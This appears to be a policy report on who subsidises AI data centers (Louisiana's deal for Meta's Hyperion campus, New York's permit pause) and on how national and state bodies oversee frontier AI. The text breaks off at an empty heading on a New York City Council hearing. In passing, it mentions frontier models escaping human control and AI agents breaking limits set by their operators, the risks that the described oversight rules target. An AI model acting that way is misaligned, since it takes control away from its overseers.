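# Local Support for Data Centers and National Oversight of Frontier AI

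## Who grants support to data centers and who oversees frontier AI

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Developers train a model by passing huge amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips, and running the finished model for customers takes more of the same chips. Much of the cost is for these computers and the substations, generators and cooling equipment that keep them working. In the United States, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta build these sites with public support, meaning anything of value that a public body gives a project, including tax relief, land, roads and pipes, power arrangements and faster permits. States, counties, cities and state electricity regulators (the granting bodies) provide much of this support.

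Other institutions study what the models can do. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. National governments worry about their misuse or escape from human control because they might, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a small center that tests such models, and the European Union has an AI Office that enforces rules on them. These AI safety authorities are seldom party to data center deals. A national government that wanted to coordinate or override the terms of local deals would have to start from the current division of powers.

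### What support a data center gets, and from whom

The most expensive state subsidy for data centers is an exemption from sales tax, which the state legislature grants by statute. Companies ordinarily owe this tax on servers they buy for their own use. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska 2025), a study for the watchdog group Good Jobs First, reports that the exemptions typically cover construction materials, servers, racks, cabling, backup generators, batteries, chillers and security equipment. Servers wear out every two to five years, so companies benefit again each time they replace them. A state agency, usually the one for economic development, certifies that a project meets the statute's conditions. This step involves little judgment. Most of the thresholds were set when data centers were far smaller, and the study calls the exemptions "virtually automatic".

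Counties and cities control property tax and land use. They can grant or refuse data centers a tax abatement, which reduces property tax for a set number of years, and they can decide whether to rezone farmland, extend water lines and speed up permits. *State Responses to Data Center Growth* (Miller, 2026), a presentation for the National Conference of State Legislatures, cites a survey of all 92 Indiana counties in which none had approved the state's optional data center exemption as of May 2024. In Box Elder County, Utah, the commission voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre project despite local protests, and officials cited national security among their reasons, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. The same article reports that local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of development in 2025.

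The third body that grants support is the utility commission, the state regulator that approves electricity rates, supply contracts and new power plants. Its support is harder to see. A utility may offer a data center a discounted rate, often without disclosing its value, or build lines and substations that other customers partly pay for through their bills. Many states are considering special tariffs (published prices and terms) for very large users, so that data centers pay those connection costs themselves. In some states the energy commission also decides where a large consumer may connect to the grid, which largely determines where a data center can be built.

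### The scale of state support

Thirty-eight states had dedicated tax incentives for data centers by April 2026, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Georgia, Virginia and Texas each reported losing at least $1 billion a year. Fourteen states did not disclose their losses: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. Louisiana is home to one of Meta's largest projects.

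The published figures are unreliable. The Texas comptroller estimated in February 2023 that the exemption would cost about $130 million in fiscal 2025, but put the figure at $1 billion in January 2025. Virginia changed its method and raised its figure for fiscal 2022 from $81 million to $411 million. Illinois stopped publishing an annual loss figure in fiscal 2023 (Hong, 2026, *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*), although the number of projects with the exemption had grown from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024. Good Jobs First campaigns for states to cancel these subsidies, but its totals come mostly from the states' own reports and are probably too low for most states.

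In return, states mainly ask for investment and jobs. Of the 37 states with incentives in February 2026, Miller counted 32 that set a minimum investment, from $5 million to $500 million, and 17 that required new jobs, from 5 to 50 full-time positions. Hong gives a slightly different investment range, from $2 million in parts of Maryland to $450 million in Kentucky. Virginia requires $150 million and at least 50 jobs that pay over 150% of the local average wage, while New York has no minimum investment. Job requirements are low because data centers employ few people once they are running. Miller puts permanent staff at roughly 10 to 20, compared with up to 1,500 workers during construction. Legislators have recently proposed or adopted further conditions on construction wages, green-building certificates and payments to local governments. None of the conditions in Miller's survey concerns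 the AI models that will be trained in the data centers.

### Are most concessions local?

People often describe data center support as a local matter. Judged by the number of decisions, this is plausible, since a single project may need one state certificate and then a series of county and city votes on zoning, abatements, water and roads. Nobody seems to have counted these decisions nationally.

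Measuring support by value gives a different result because of how sales tax works. In most states the rate combines a state share and a local share, and when a state certifies a data center, it typically waives both. LeRoy and Tarczynska give enough detail on four states to separate the shares.

| State and year | Total sales-tax loss | Part that fell on local governments |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2025 | $296 million | $136 million (46%) |
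| Virginia, fiscal 2023 | $928.6 million | about $246 million (26%), including regional taxes |
| Tennessee, 2025 | $103.6 million | $27 million (26%) |
| Washington, 2025 | $112 million | $26 million (23%) |

Local governments bore between a quarter and almost half of the loss, although the state legislature alone decided on the exemption. A county in Georgia can therefore lose sales tax revenue on a data center without having voted for the exemption.

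These totals leave out most local property tax abatements and every electricity discount, because LeRoy and Tarczynska studied only state programs. In a state without a sales tax, such as Oregon, local property tax abatements make up most of the support. The largest *measured* concessions are state ones. Local abatements might change that ranking, but nobody can tell while so many governments don't publish the figures.

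The federal government also supports data centers, through a tax rule that companies don't have to negotiate. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the cost of qualifying equipment from its taxable income in the year it starts using the equipment, instead of over several years. The company saves the same amount of tax either way, but gets the savings sooner. Hong cites a Tax Foundation estimate that a $5 billion data center could easily spend $1 billion on equipment each year. At the 21% federal rate, deducting $1 billion saves $210 million in tax. Spread evenly over five years, the savings would be $42 million a year, worth about $181 million today at an 8% discount rate. Taking the whole deduction at once is therefore worth about $29 million more. A sales-tax exemption at 6%, the combined rate in Loudoun County, Virginia, would save the company $60 million on the same purchase without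 raising its later taxes.

The real depreciation schedule is more front-loaded than the one in this example, which makes the federal gain somewhat smaller. The federal figure can't simply be added to the state ones, because the federal break defers tax while the state breaks waive it. Congress can already use depreciation rules to influence the economics of every large site, wherever it is. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed a bill that would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers without a high-grade green-building certificate, as the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains. Warner put his rules for testing frontier models in a separate bill.

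### What the national authorities may do

The American authority on frontier AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. CAISSI tests models that developers agree to share and writes guidance, but it can't compel a company to do anything. In October 2026, for example, it issued ten voluntary practices for handling cases where AI agents break the limits their operators set, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported.

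*Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU.*, an Associated Press story that El Comercio ran in Peru in November 2026, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure on its findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it money and attention. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the center in law. Without such a statute, an administration can reshape the center at will.

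President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave the main role in pre-release testing to agencies other than NIST, which is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies consult. Under the order, the government builds a classified set of tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. This section of the order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. The order includes state and local authorities as recipients of tools for defending their own networks.

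The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis for members of Congress, notes that a voluntary framework misses anyone who declines to take part. Outsiders also can't easily judge how the framework works in practice. The administration finalized it in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the president on September 9 to ask for its release.

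On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company commits to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The companies choose their own auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it lacks a federal requirement, penalties and an agency to supervise compliance. On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). It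 is to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The list in Trump's announcement, as quoted in KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), doesn't mention states or counties.

The only binding American action against a frontier model was an export control imposed by the Commerce Department. On June 12, 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, and it switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners for one of the models. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported, but its legal basis is uncertain. The law firm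 Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had held in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that an Anthropic customer had already sued. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear.

Congress may yet create firmer powers. Warner's other bill would require developers to give the NSA access at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day, though the government could not block the release. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10 goes further and would generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Both remain proposals,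 and Democrats, who won both chambers in the November elections, had not settled on an approach by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute has more money and staff than the American center but no more legal power. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and relies on developers' consent to test models before and after release.

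The EU AI Office enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers apply to models and their developers, so they give the Office no say in whether a region should subsidize a data center.

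### The mismatch

Between the granting bodies and the national authorities there is a mismatch with four parts: legal mandate, expertise, information and incentive.

Each institution's legal mandate determines what it reviews. A state agency looks at investment and jobs, a county considers land and revenue, and a utility commission checks whether rates are fair and the grid is reliable. A commission that refused an electricity supply contract because of a company's AI safety record would invite a lawsuit. National authorities' powers, where they have any, cover models, releases and foreign users rather than the local effects of data centers.

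The federal government also has more expertise than local governments. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network takes specialists and, under Executive Order 14409, classified benchmarks. Box Elder's commissioners could cite national security but had no evident means of checking the claim. The federal advantage is limited, though. The government's civilian testing center operates on $10 million a year and has less expertise than the NSA and the AI companies.

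Local and federal officials know even less about each other's work. A county learns how much land, water and power a project will use, but not which models will run there, and those may change several times during a 20-year exemption. Federal test results stay confidential. A federal official trying to find out what support a frontier developer receives would find that 14 states don't publish even a total.

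A data center brings construction work and tax revenue to one place, while a dangerous model could cause harm anywhere, so a county has little reason to give up a project to protect people elsewhere. A state that asked for safety commitments would also risk losing the project to one of the 37 other states that offer incentives. National governments would bear more of the harm, but they have their own reason to hurry. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal. Moving a decision to Washington would change the decision-maker's incentives, but not necessarily in favor of caution.

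### Four legal ideas

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's rule. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress may also expressly displace state rules in a field. States also preempt the rules of their counties and cities, which have only the powers the state gives them. West Virginia, for example, has forbidden counties and municipalities to limit data centers "in any way".

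Conditional funding is money that a higher government gives a recipient only if it meets stated terms, which the recipient may refuse. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold a small part of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it found that threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid funding went too far, because no state could realistically refuse the terms. The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws relies on conditional funding.

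Under prior approval, a deal has no effect until a higher authority has reviewed it. In one respect this is the strongest of these instruments, because the higher government doesn't have to discover a bad deal afterwards and undo it. The United States has no general system of prior approval for state tax breaks.

The fourth idea is a limit on Congress, which may not order states to carry out a federal program. This is called the anti-commandeering rule. The Supreme Court applied it in 1997 to a law that made local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. Congress therefore could not instruct a state development agency to inspect a company's AI safety plan before signing a deal with the company. It probably could not forbid states to grant an exemption without such a plan either, because in 2018 the Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting, and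 held that forbidding a state to pass a law violates the rule just as ordering it to pass one does. Congress can still regulate the companies directly, for example by making it illegal to train a frontier model in a data center that fails a federal standard, whatever the county or the state had promised the owner.

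## Louisiana and Meta: what a state asks in return for support

Meta is building its largest computer cluster for training AI models in Richland Parish, in northeast Louisiana (a parish is the state's equivalent of a county). The campus, Hyperion, will have nearly 10 million square feet of space and 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Louisiana Economic Development's press release of July 13, 2026, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Meta first presented it as a $10 billion project with 500 permanent jobs. It now plans to spend more than $50 billion and promises about 1,000 permanent jobs. The state legislature, the state's economic development agency, the parish and the utility commission all had a part in the deal.

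### The legislature and the 2024 exemption

Louisiana had no sales-tax exemption for data centers when Meta's negotiators came looking for a site in early 2024. They liked one in Richland Parish that the state already owned and had certified for industrial development. But according to *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025), they called the project a non-starter unless Meta could buy its servers and equipment free of sales tax. Lawmakers couldn't take up tax bills in the session that began on March 11.

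House members amended House Bill 827, which had dealt only with fiber-optic cables in underserved areas, to cover data centers. The bill passed the House 83 to 4 and the Senate 35 to 0. Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 730* (2024) provided the tax break as a rebate, and an amendment that took effect in December 2024 made it an outright exemption.

Legislators mostly discussed what other states offered. Mckendry (2026), in *Louisiana Democrats helped bring Meta to the state. Some regret their votes*, quotes the bill's lead sponsor, Representative Turner: "We just need to follow what neighboring states have done." The legislature's fiscal office warned that it couldn't determine the cost without knowing the number and size of the projects that would qualify. It thought the state might lose tens of millions of dollars a year or more, and local governments similar amounts. Representative Kyle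 Green, who chairs the House Democrats, now says he would probably have voted differently. He objects to the size of the giveaway and the strain on the power grid.

The conditions the legislature did write are easy for a company like Meta to meet. Louisiana's *RS 47:305.73* defines a data center as a facility whose main business is processing, storing, retrieving or communicating data, whatever the data or purpose. The operator must swear that it intends to invest at least $200 million by July 2029 and that the project will create at least 50 new permanent jobs. Meta currently plans 250 times the required investment and 20 times the required jobs, so it could cut its plans by nine-tenths and still qualify. According to a fiscal note for the legislature, the bill also didn't define "capital investment", which makes a shortfall harder to prove.

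The exemption lasts 20 years, and the state may extend it by 10. Developers had claimed only $39 million by mid-September 2026, but the total will rise quickly as the servers arrive. For each percentage point of tax waived, the state and its local governments lose $100 million on every $10 billion of equipment. The revenue department says it lacks the data to forecast the loss. *Gabe Firment backed tax breaks for unpopular data centers* (2026), published by the partisan outlet American Journal News, gives a projected loss of $1.71 billion in state revenue next year but doesn't name the forecaster. State Senator Jay Morris counters that Louisiana is gaining revenue overall and points to the increase in Richland Parish.

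### Louisiana Economic Development and its eight areas

Louisiana Economic Development (LED), the state agency that recruits companies, runs the exemption. It certifies a project based on the operator's sworn statement and then signs an agreement with the operator. The agreement must let the state end the exemption, and let state and local tax collectors recover the unpaid tax, if the operator fails to meet its obligations or LED decides that the operator won't be able to meet them. LED may also add "any additional conditions that it deems appropriate".

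The legislature did not list the subjects that last power covers. As it is worded, LED could ask a company how it tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as about water. A court might decide that "appropriate" conditions must relate to economic development, but no such case seems to have arisen.

Governor Jeff Landry used this power in the summer of 2026, after reports that Meta's project could add $8 a month to residents' electric bills. In Louisiana Office of the Governor's *Executive Order Number 26-058*, signed on June 25, he directed LED to write conditions into every agreement and to make companies commit to eight areas:

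1. Protecting Louisiana ratepayers. Large customers pay in full for the extra generation, transmission and other infrastructure they need.
2. Investing in grid resiliency and long-term reliability, through upfront contributions, long-term service agreements and joint planning of transmission lines.
3. Supporting communities and workforce development, with good jobs and training partnerships with Louisiana colleges.
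4. Contributing meaningfully to local tax bases, so that schools, roads, drainage and healthcare benefit.
5. Operating responsibly with natural resources, including efficient use of water and energy.
6. Advancing community investment, such as support for nonprofits, science education and digital literacy.
7. Strengthening the state's innovation economy, for example through cloud credits or mentoring for startups.
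8. Maintaining transparency and accountability, through construction oversight, performance obligations and regular coordination with state and local leaders.

None of the eight areas concerns the models that a company will train or run in the data center. Landry mentions artificial intelligence three times in the order, once in the preamble as something Louisiana's energy can power and twice as a subject in which companies should help train residents. The eighth area, transparency, could in principle cover models, but the order ties it to the promises that companies make to Louisiana citizens. Landry also requires LED to weigh each project's demands on water, electricity, land and other natural resources against its benefits, but the order does not include the danger that a model might pose to people in other states in that comparison.

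LED announced the finished framework on October 29, 2026, according to Baton Rouge Business Report's *Louisiana tightens data center tax breaks* (2026). Companies can now apply only by invitation. They fill in a 17-page application on their expected power demand, investment, employment and water use, and explain how they will measure performance and make up for shortfalls. *Louisiana tightens data center tax break requirements* (Mckendry, 2026) found no uniform financial penalties in the application and no schedule for progress reports. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, complained that LED has no clear standard for judging the answers and no way to force a company to comply. The second complaint is only half right, because LED can't order a company to hire anyone but can end the exemption and collect the tax, which is a serious threat to a project of Hyperion's size.

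KPEL's *Landry Adds Data Center Tax Break Conditions for Future Louisiana Deals* reports that LED reviews the submissions with help from the Public Service Commission, the state's energy and environment departments, and the utility that would supply the project. The utility is an odd choice, because it earns money by building plants for the applicant. Landry's order gives LED a longer list of bodies to consult, including the revenue department, the state's higher education boards and affected local governments. Neither list includes a federal body or an agency that tests AI models.

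LED does follow Washington in some things, including vocabulary. It now calls data centers "digital factories", and its chief innovation officer, Josh Fleig, said the agency was copying the federal government's change from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Landry explained the new name by saying that the facilities make "digital widgets", including applications for Claude and ChatGPT, according to O'Donoghue's *Why Gov. Landry now calls data centers 'digital factories'*. A governor who thinks of models this way is unlikely to ask how a company tests them.

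It is unclear whether the new terms bind Meta. Louisiana Economic Development (LED) certified some of the state's largest projects before the framework existed, and its October announcement doesn't mention them. Landry's order can be read either way. It makes the framework a condition of "continued participation" in the exemption, which suggests that existing recipients must comply. But the section on weighing costs and benefits covers "any new data center", and LED's June press release, *Louisiana Sets New National Standard for Responsible Industrial Growth*, refers to "future large-load investments".

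The contract may matter more than the wording of the order. The US Constitution limits a state's power to rewrite its own contracts, so LED probably needs Meta's consent to add terms, unless the existing agreement already allows changes. Hyperion's growth from $10 billion to $50 billion may not have given LED a new chance to add them, because the statute lets a facility that LED has already approved make tax-free purchases for expansion. In that case, LED's next certain chance is the renewal in the mid-2040s.

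### Richland Parish

The 2024 exemption waived the local sales tax on Hyperion's servers without a vote by the parish that hosts them. During the debate, Representative Denise Marcelle asked whether local governments could play a larger role, but the statute leaves certification to LED alone. Local tax collectors become involved only if a company breaks its agreement, in which case they may recover their share.

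Local governments keep their authority over land use, as Louisiana Economic Development stresses in *Louisiana Leading the Next Generation of Data Centers*, a web page that answers common objections. Zoning and noise rules apply to data centers as they do to any other building. In Richland Parish this power probably mattered less than usual, since the state owned the site and had already certified it for industry. Zoning also deals with a building's effects on its surroundings, so a parish that refused a permit because the models inside might help hackers on another continent would have a hard time defending the refusal in court.

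Local governments may also be supporting Hyperion through its electricity supplier, Entergy Louisiana, which applied for a local property tax exemption on a gas-fired plant that will serve Meta. The exemption would be worth an estimated $237 million over 10 years, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Entergy seeks $237 million tax exemption to help with Meta infrastructure*. Entergy applied under a general state program for industry, so the cost wouldn't appear in any total for data center incentives.

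### The Public Service Commission and Entergy's power plants

Hyperion needs far more electricity than Entergy could supply from its existing plants. The Louisiana Public Service Commission, which has five elected members, approved three new gas plants for the campus in 2025. In March 2026 Entergy asked for seven more, plus batteries and transmission lines, at an initial price of more than $15 billion. Each of the ten plants would produce 754 megawatts. Together they could power New Orleans six times over, according to The Lens' *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (2026). Its author, Paul Arbaje, works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that is fighting the application.

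The commission has to decide whether the plants are in the public interest. In practice, its members have treated this as a question of jobs, reliability and electric bills. In testimony about the first plants, Entergy's chief executive, Phillip May, said that new industrial customers bring jobs and better schools, streets and parks, BIZ Magazine reported. Commissioner Davante Lewis opened a conference on guidelines for very large customers by saying he wanted adequate consumer protections, according to the transcript in the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Nonbinding Guidelines Related to Large Load Customers* (2026).

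Entergy has a 20-year contract to supply Meta with power. It estimates that the new generating equipment, which costs about $13.6 billion, will be 75% paid off when the contract ends. If Meta doesn't renew, that leaves about $3.4 billion for other customers to pay. Meta says that it covers the cost of the infrastructure it uses and that its agreements will save Entergy's customers $2.65 billion over 20 years. Outsiders can't properly check either claim because the supply contract is confidential.

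The commission is using a faster procedure, known as the Lightning Amendment, that it created in late 2025. The procedure lets the commission decide within about nine months and doesn't require the utility to seek competing bids to build the plants. According to News From The States, the commission can use it only if LED endorses the project in writing and verifies how much power the project needs. LED therefore has influence over the electricity decision as well as the tax exemption, and could refuse to endorse a project if the company withheld information.

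A dispute over documents in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how the commission would treat a question about AI. Meta isn't a party to the case, so the groups opposing Entergy can't question it directly and asked for a subpoena. The administrative law judge (the official who hears evidence for the commission) ordered Meta to hand over documents on the investment and permanent jobs it expected and on its electricity demand. Meta objected and lost, then appealed to the full commission. On August 12, after an hour and a half of public testimony in favor of the subpoena, three of the four commissioners present voted to cancel it. Arbaje writes that they gave no reasons at the meeting or in the written order. His group and the Alliance for Affordable Energy have appealed to a state court in Baton Rouge.

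Jobs and power demand are the commission's ordinary business, and Entergy cited both as benefits of its plants. If commissioners won't make Meta document those benefits, they are unlikely to demand its safety tests. They could still address frontier AI indirectly, through rates. In June 2026, as the previous section described, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for everybody. A similar federal order against Meta could leave Hyperion using much less power than Entergy planned for, and a commissioner could reasonably ask who would then pay for the gas plants.

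The commission can refuse the seven plants or attach conditions to its approval, but it regulates Entergy, so any condition would affect Meta only through its supply contract. The vote was still pending on December 1, when *'LaPolitics': Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?* (Alford and Jacobs, 2026) reported growing opposition among landowners and environmentalists.

### Secrecy and competition between states

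Companies looking for a site usually ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before revealing their plans. State Representative Gabe Firment signed one in September 2026 to attend a private meeting about a data center in Rapides Parish. He told reporters afterwards that he "would not sign one again" because many of his constituents weren't comfortable with it. Public Service Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan, who voted to cancel the Meta subpoena, has said that these agreements "struck a chord" with voters.

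The agreements protect real commercial interests, since land prices jump when a buyer's name becomes public. They also cut officials off from outside advice. A parish official could hardly ask a federal testing center about a company's safety record without revealing the company's identity. The main terms are usually fixed by the time the company announces the project, so raising a new subject then means asking to reopen the deal.

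Competition also limits the terms a state sets. Turner wanted Louisiana to match Mississippi, Arkansas, Texas, Alabama and Tennessee, and a state that copies its neighbors' terms won't include a condition that none of them has. LED says the exemption was a "true go/no-go factor" for Meta, but LED has a program to defend, and Meta had reason to say the same because it was bargaining. Representative Edmond Jordan doubts that the 2024 law brought the data centers. If he is right, Louisiana could have asked for more, though nobody in the state could have known that while Meta was still choosing a site.

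Texas has been less concerned than Louisiana about losing projects. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new data center connections to the state's power grid until the state had completed audits. In September he told environmental regulators to stop issuing permits for data centers until those audits were finished. Like Louisiana's measures, these concern electricity and the environment, but they are much harsher. Local voters have been just as wary, and in November communities across the country approved at least 44 ballot measures restricting data centers. All of these measures restrict buildings, so a company that a town turns away can train the same model somewhere else.

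### Who could have asked about frontier AI

LED had the clearest opportunity, because it can put any "appropriate" condition into an agreement and recover the tax if the company breaks it. The White House accord, which Meta signed in September 2026, carries no penalties. But if LED copied the accord's promises on monitoring and outside audits into its next agreement with a company that had signed, the company would risk losing its tax exemption by dropping them.

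There are practical objections to this condition. LED would need someone to judge whether the audits were any good, and none of its reviewing agencies could do it. The condition would also apply only to the Louisiana facility, so a company could train its riskiest model in another state and keep the Louisiana exemption. A federal law could also override the condition. Still, LED could at least have asked for it, and so, to differing degrees, could the other bodies in the deal.

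| Body | Its decision on Hyperion | Legal footing for a question about frontier AI | What it could do about a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Created the sales-tax exemption in 2024 | Strong: it could have made safety commitments a condition of the exemption, unless federal law prevented it | Refuse or narrow the exemption for future projects |
| Governor | Chose the eight areas in June 2026, after LED had certified Meta | Strong for new agreements, through his direction of LED; none over the commission's decisions | Add a ninth area, or reject LED's framework |
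| Louisiana Economic Development | Certified the project and administers the exemption | Strong on paper: "any additional conditions that it deems appropriate" | End the exemption and let tax collectors recover the tax, if the condition is in the agreement |
| Richland Parish | Land use, on a site the state already owned | Weak: zoning covers the local effects of a building | Refuse a local permit, at the risk of a lawsuit |
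| Public Service Commission | Approved three gas plants; seven pending on December 1, 2026 | Indirect: it may ask whether limits on Meta's models could leave other customers paying for the plants | Refuse the plants or attach conditions to Entergy's approval |

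## New York: a state and a city that took up frontier AI risk themselves

None of the bodies that supported Meta's project in Louisiana asked how the company tests its models. Perhaps states and localities have neither the mandate nor the expertise to ask. New York is a good test of that explanation because the state has a law on frontier AI and is building an office to enforce it, and its largest city has questioned the AI companies in public. In 2026 the governor also paused permits for large new data centers. But New York's rules for AI developers have no connection to its rules for data centers.

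### The RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and approved its final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The act binds companies that train frontier models. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer has extra duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The act covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters or data centers. If Meta trains a model of this size at Hyperion and offers it to New Yorkers, Meta will have to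 comply.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control.

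Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model only if it leads to death, injury or one of the catastrophic harms.

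The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Breaking its own published framework counts as a violation, but the developer writes that framework, and the act gives the state no power to reject it or to block a model's release. A large developer also can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers owners, offices and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

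The act lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting requirement instead of its own, as long as the developer sends New York a copy of each report.

### New York's expertise

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, will administer the act, and large developers will pay its costs. The office is still small. In September 2026 Hochul named its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Department staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law.

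The state is also paying for outside expertise. In November Hochul launched a center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the center has $55 million in donations and capital. That is more than five times the federal testing center's annual budget, but the New York money seems to be a one-time sum and the center is still unproven. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit the same month.

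A state can give itself a mandate by passing a law, and it can hire at least some of the expertise, but it can't so easily get the classified tests that the National Security Agency runs. Developers will tell New York what they have found in their own tests, and the Binghamton center will have to show that it can check those findings.

### The pause on large data centers

Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. It pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, until the Department of Public Service finishes studying the industry's environmental effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, as The National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* points out. Projects that need only local permits can go ahead, as can those whose state applications were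 complete before July 14, although headlines called the order a moratorium.

Her reasons were electricity bills, water and noise. *New York State E.O. 62*, a section-by-section summary by ISOC LIVE, adds air quality and the danger that utilities will build expensive equipment for data centers that never open. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid. The summary mentions no danger from the AI models that would run in them.

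WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reported that Tech:NYC, a trade group representing Meta and Google, objected to the moratorium and warned that companies would invest elsewhere. A plumbers' and pipefitters' union said the moratorium would kill jobs. It probably affects a 500-megawatt data center that Stream Data Centers wants to build in an industrial park in rural Genesee County.

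Hochul also told Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, to write guidance for localities that negotiate with data center companies. The draft recommended that companies contribute $1 million per megawatt, which Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* describes as far more than host communities usually get. At that rate, the Genesee project would contribute $500 million. The guidance covers child care, schools, local infrastructure, union labor and reports on economic results, and local governments can choose whether to use it. A higher level of government can influence local deals this way without overriding local governments, and the state could easily have added a model clause on AI safety.

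The legislature had already passed its own bill in June, which would pause data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year. Companies would have to hold a public hearing and disclose the state and local incentives they had sought or received, according to The National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*. Hochul had until the end of 2026 to act on the bill.

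### The City Council hearing of October 5, 2026

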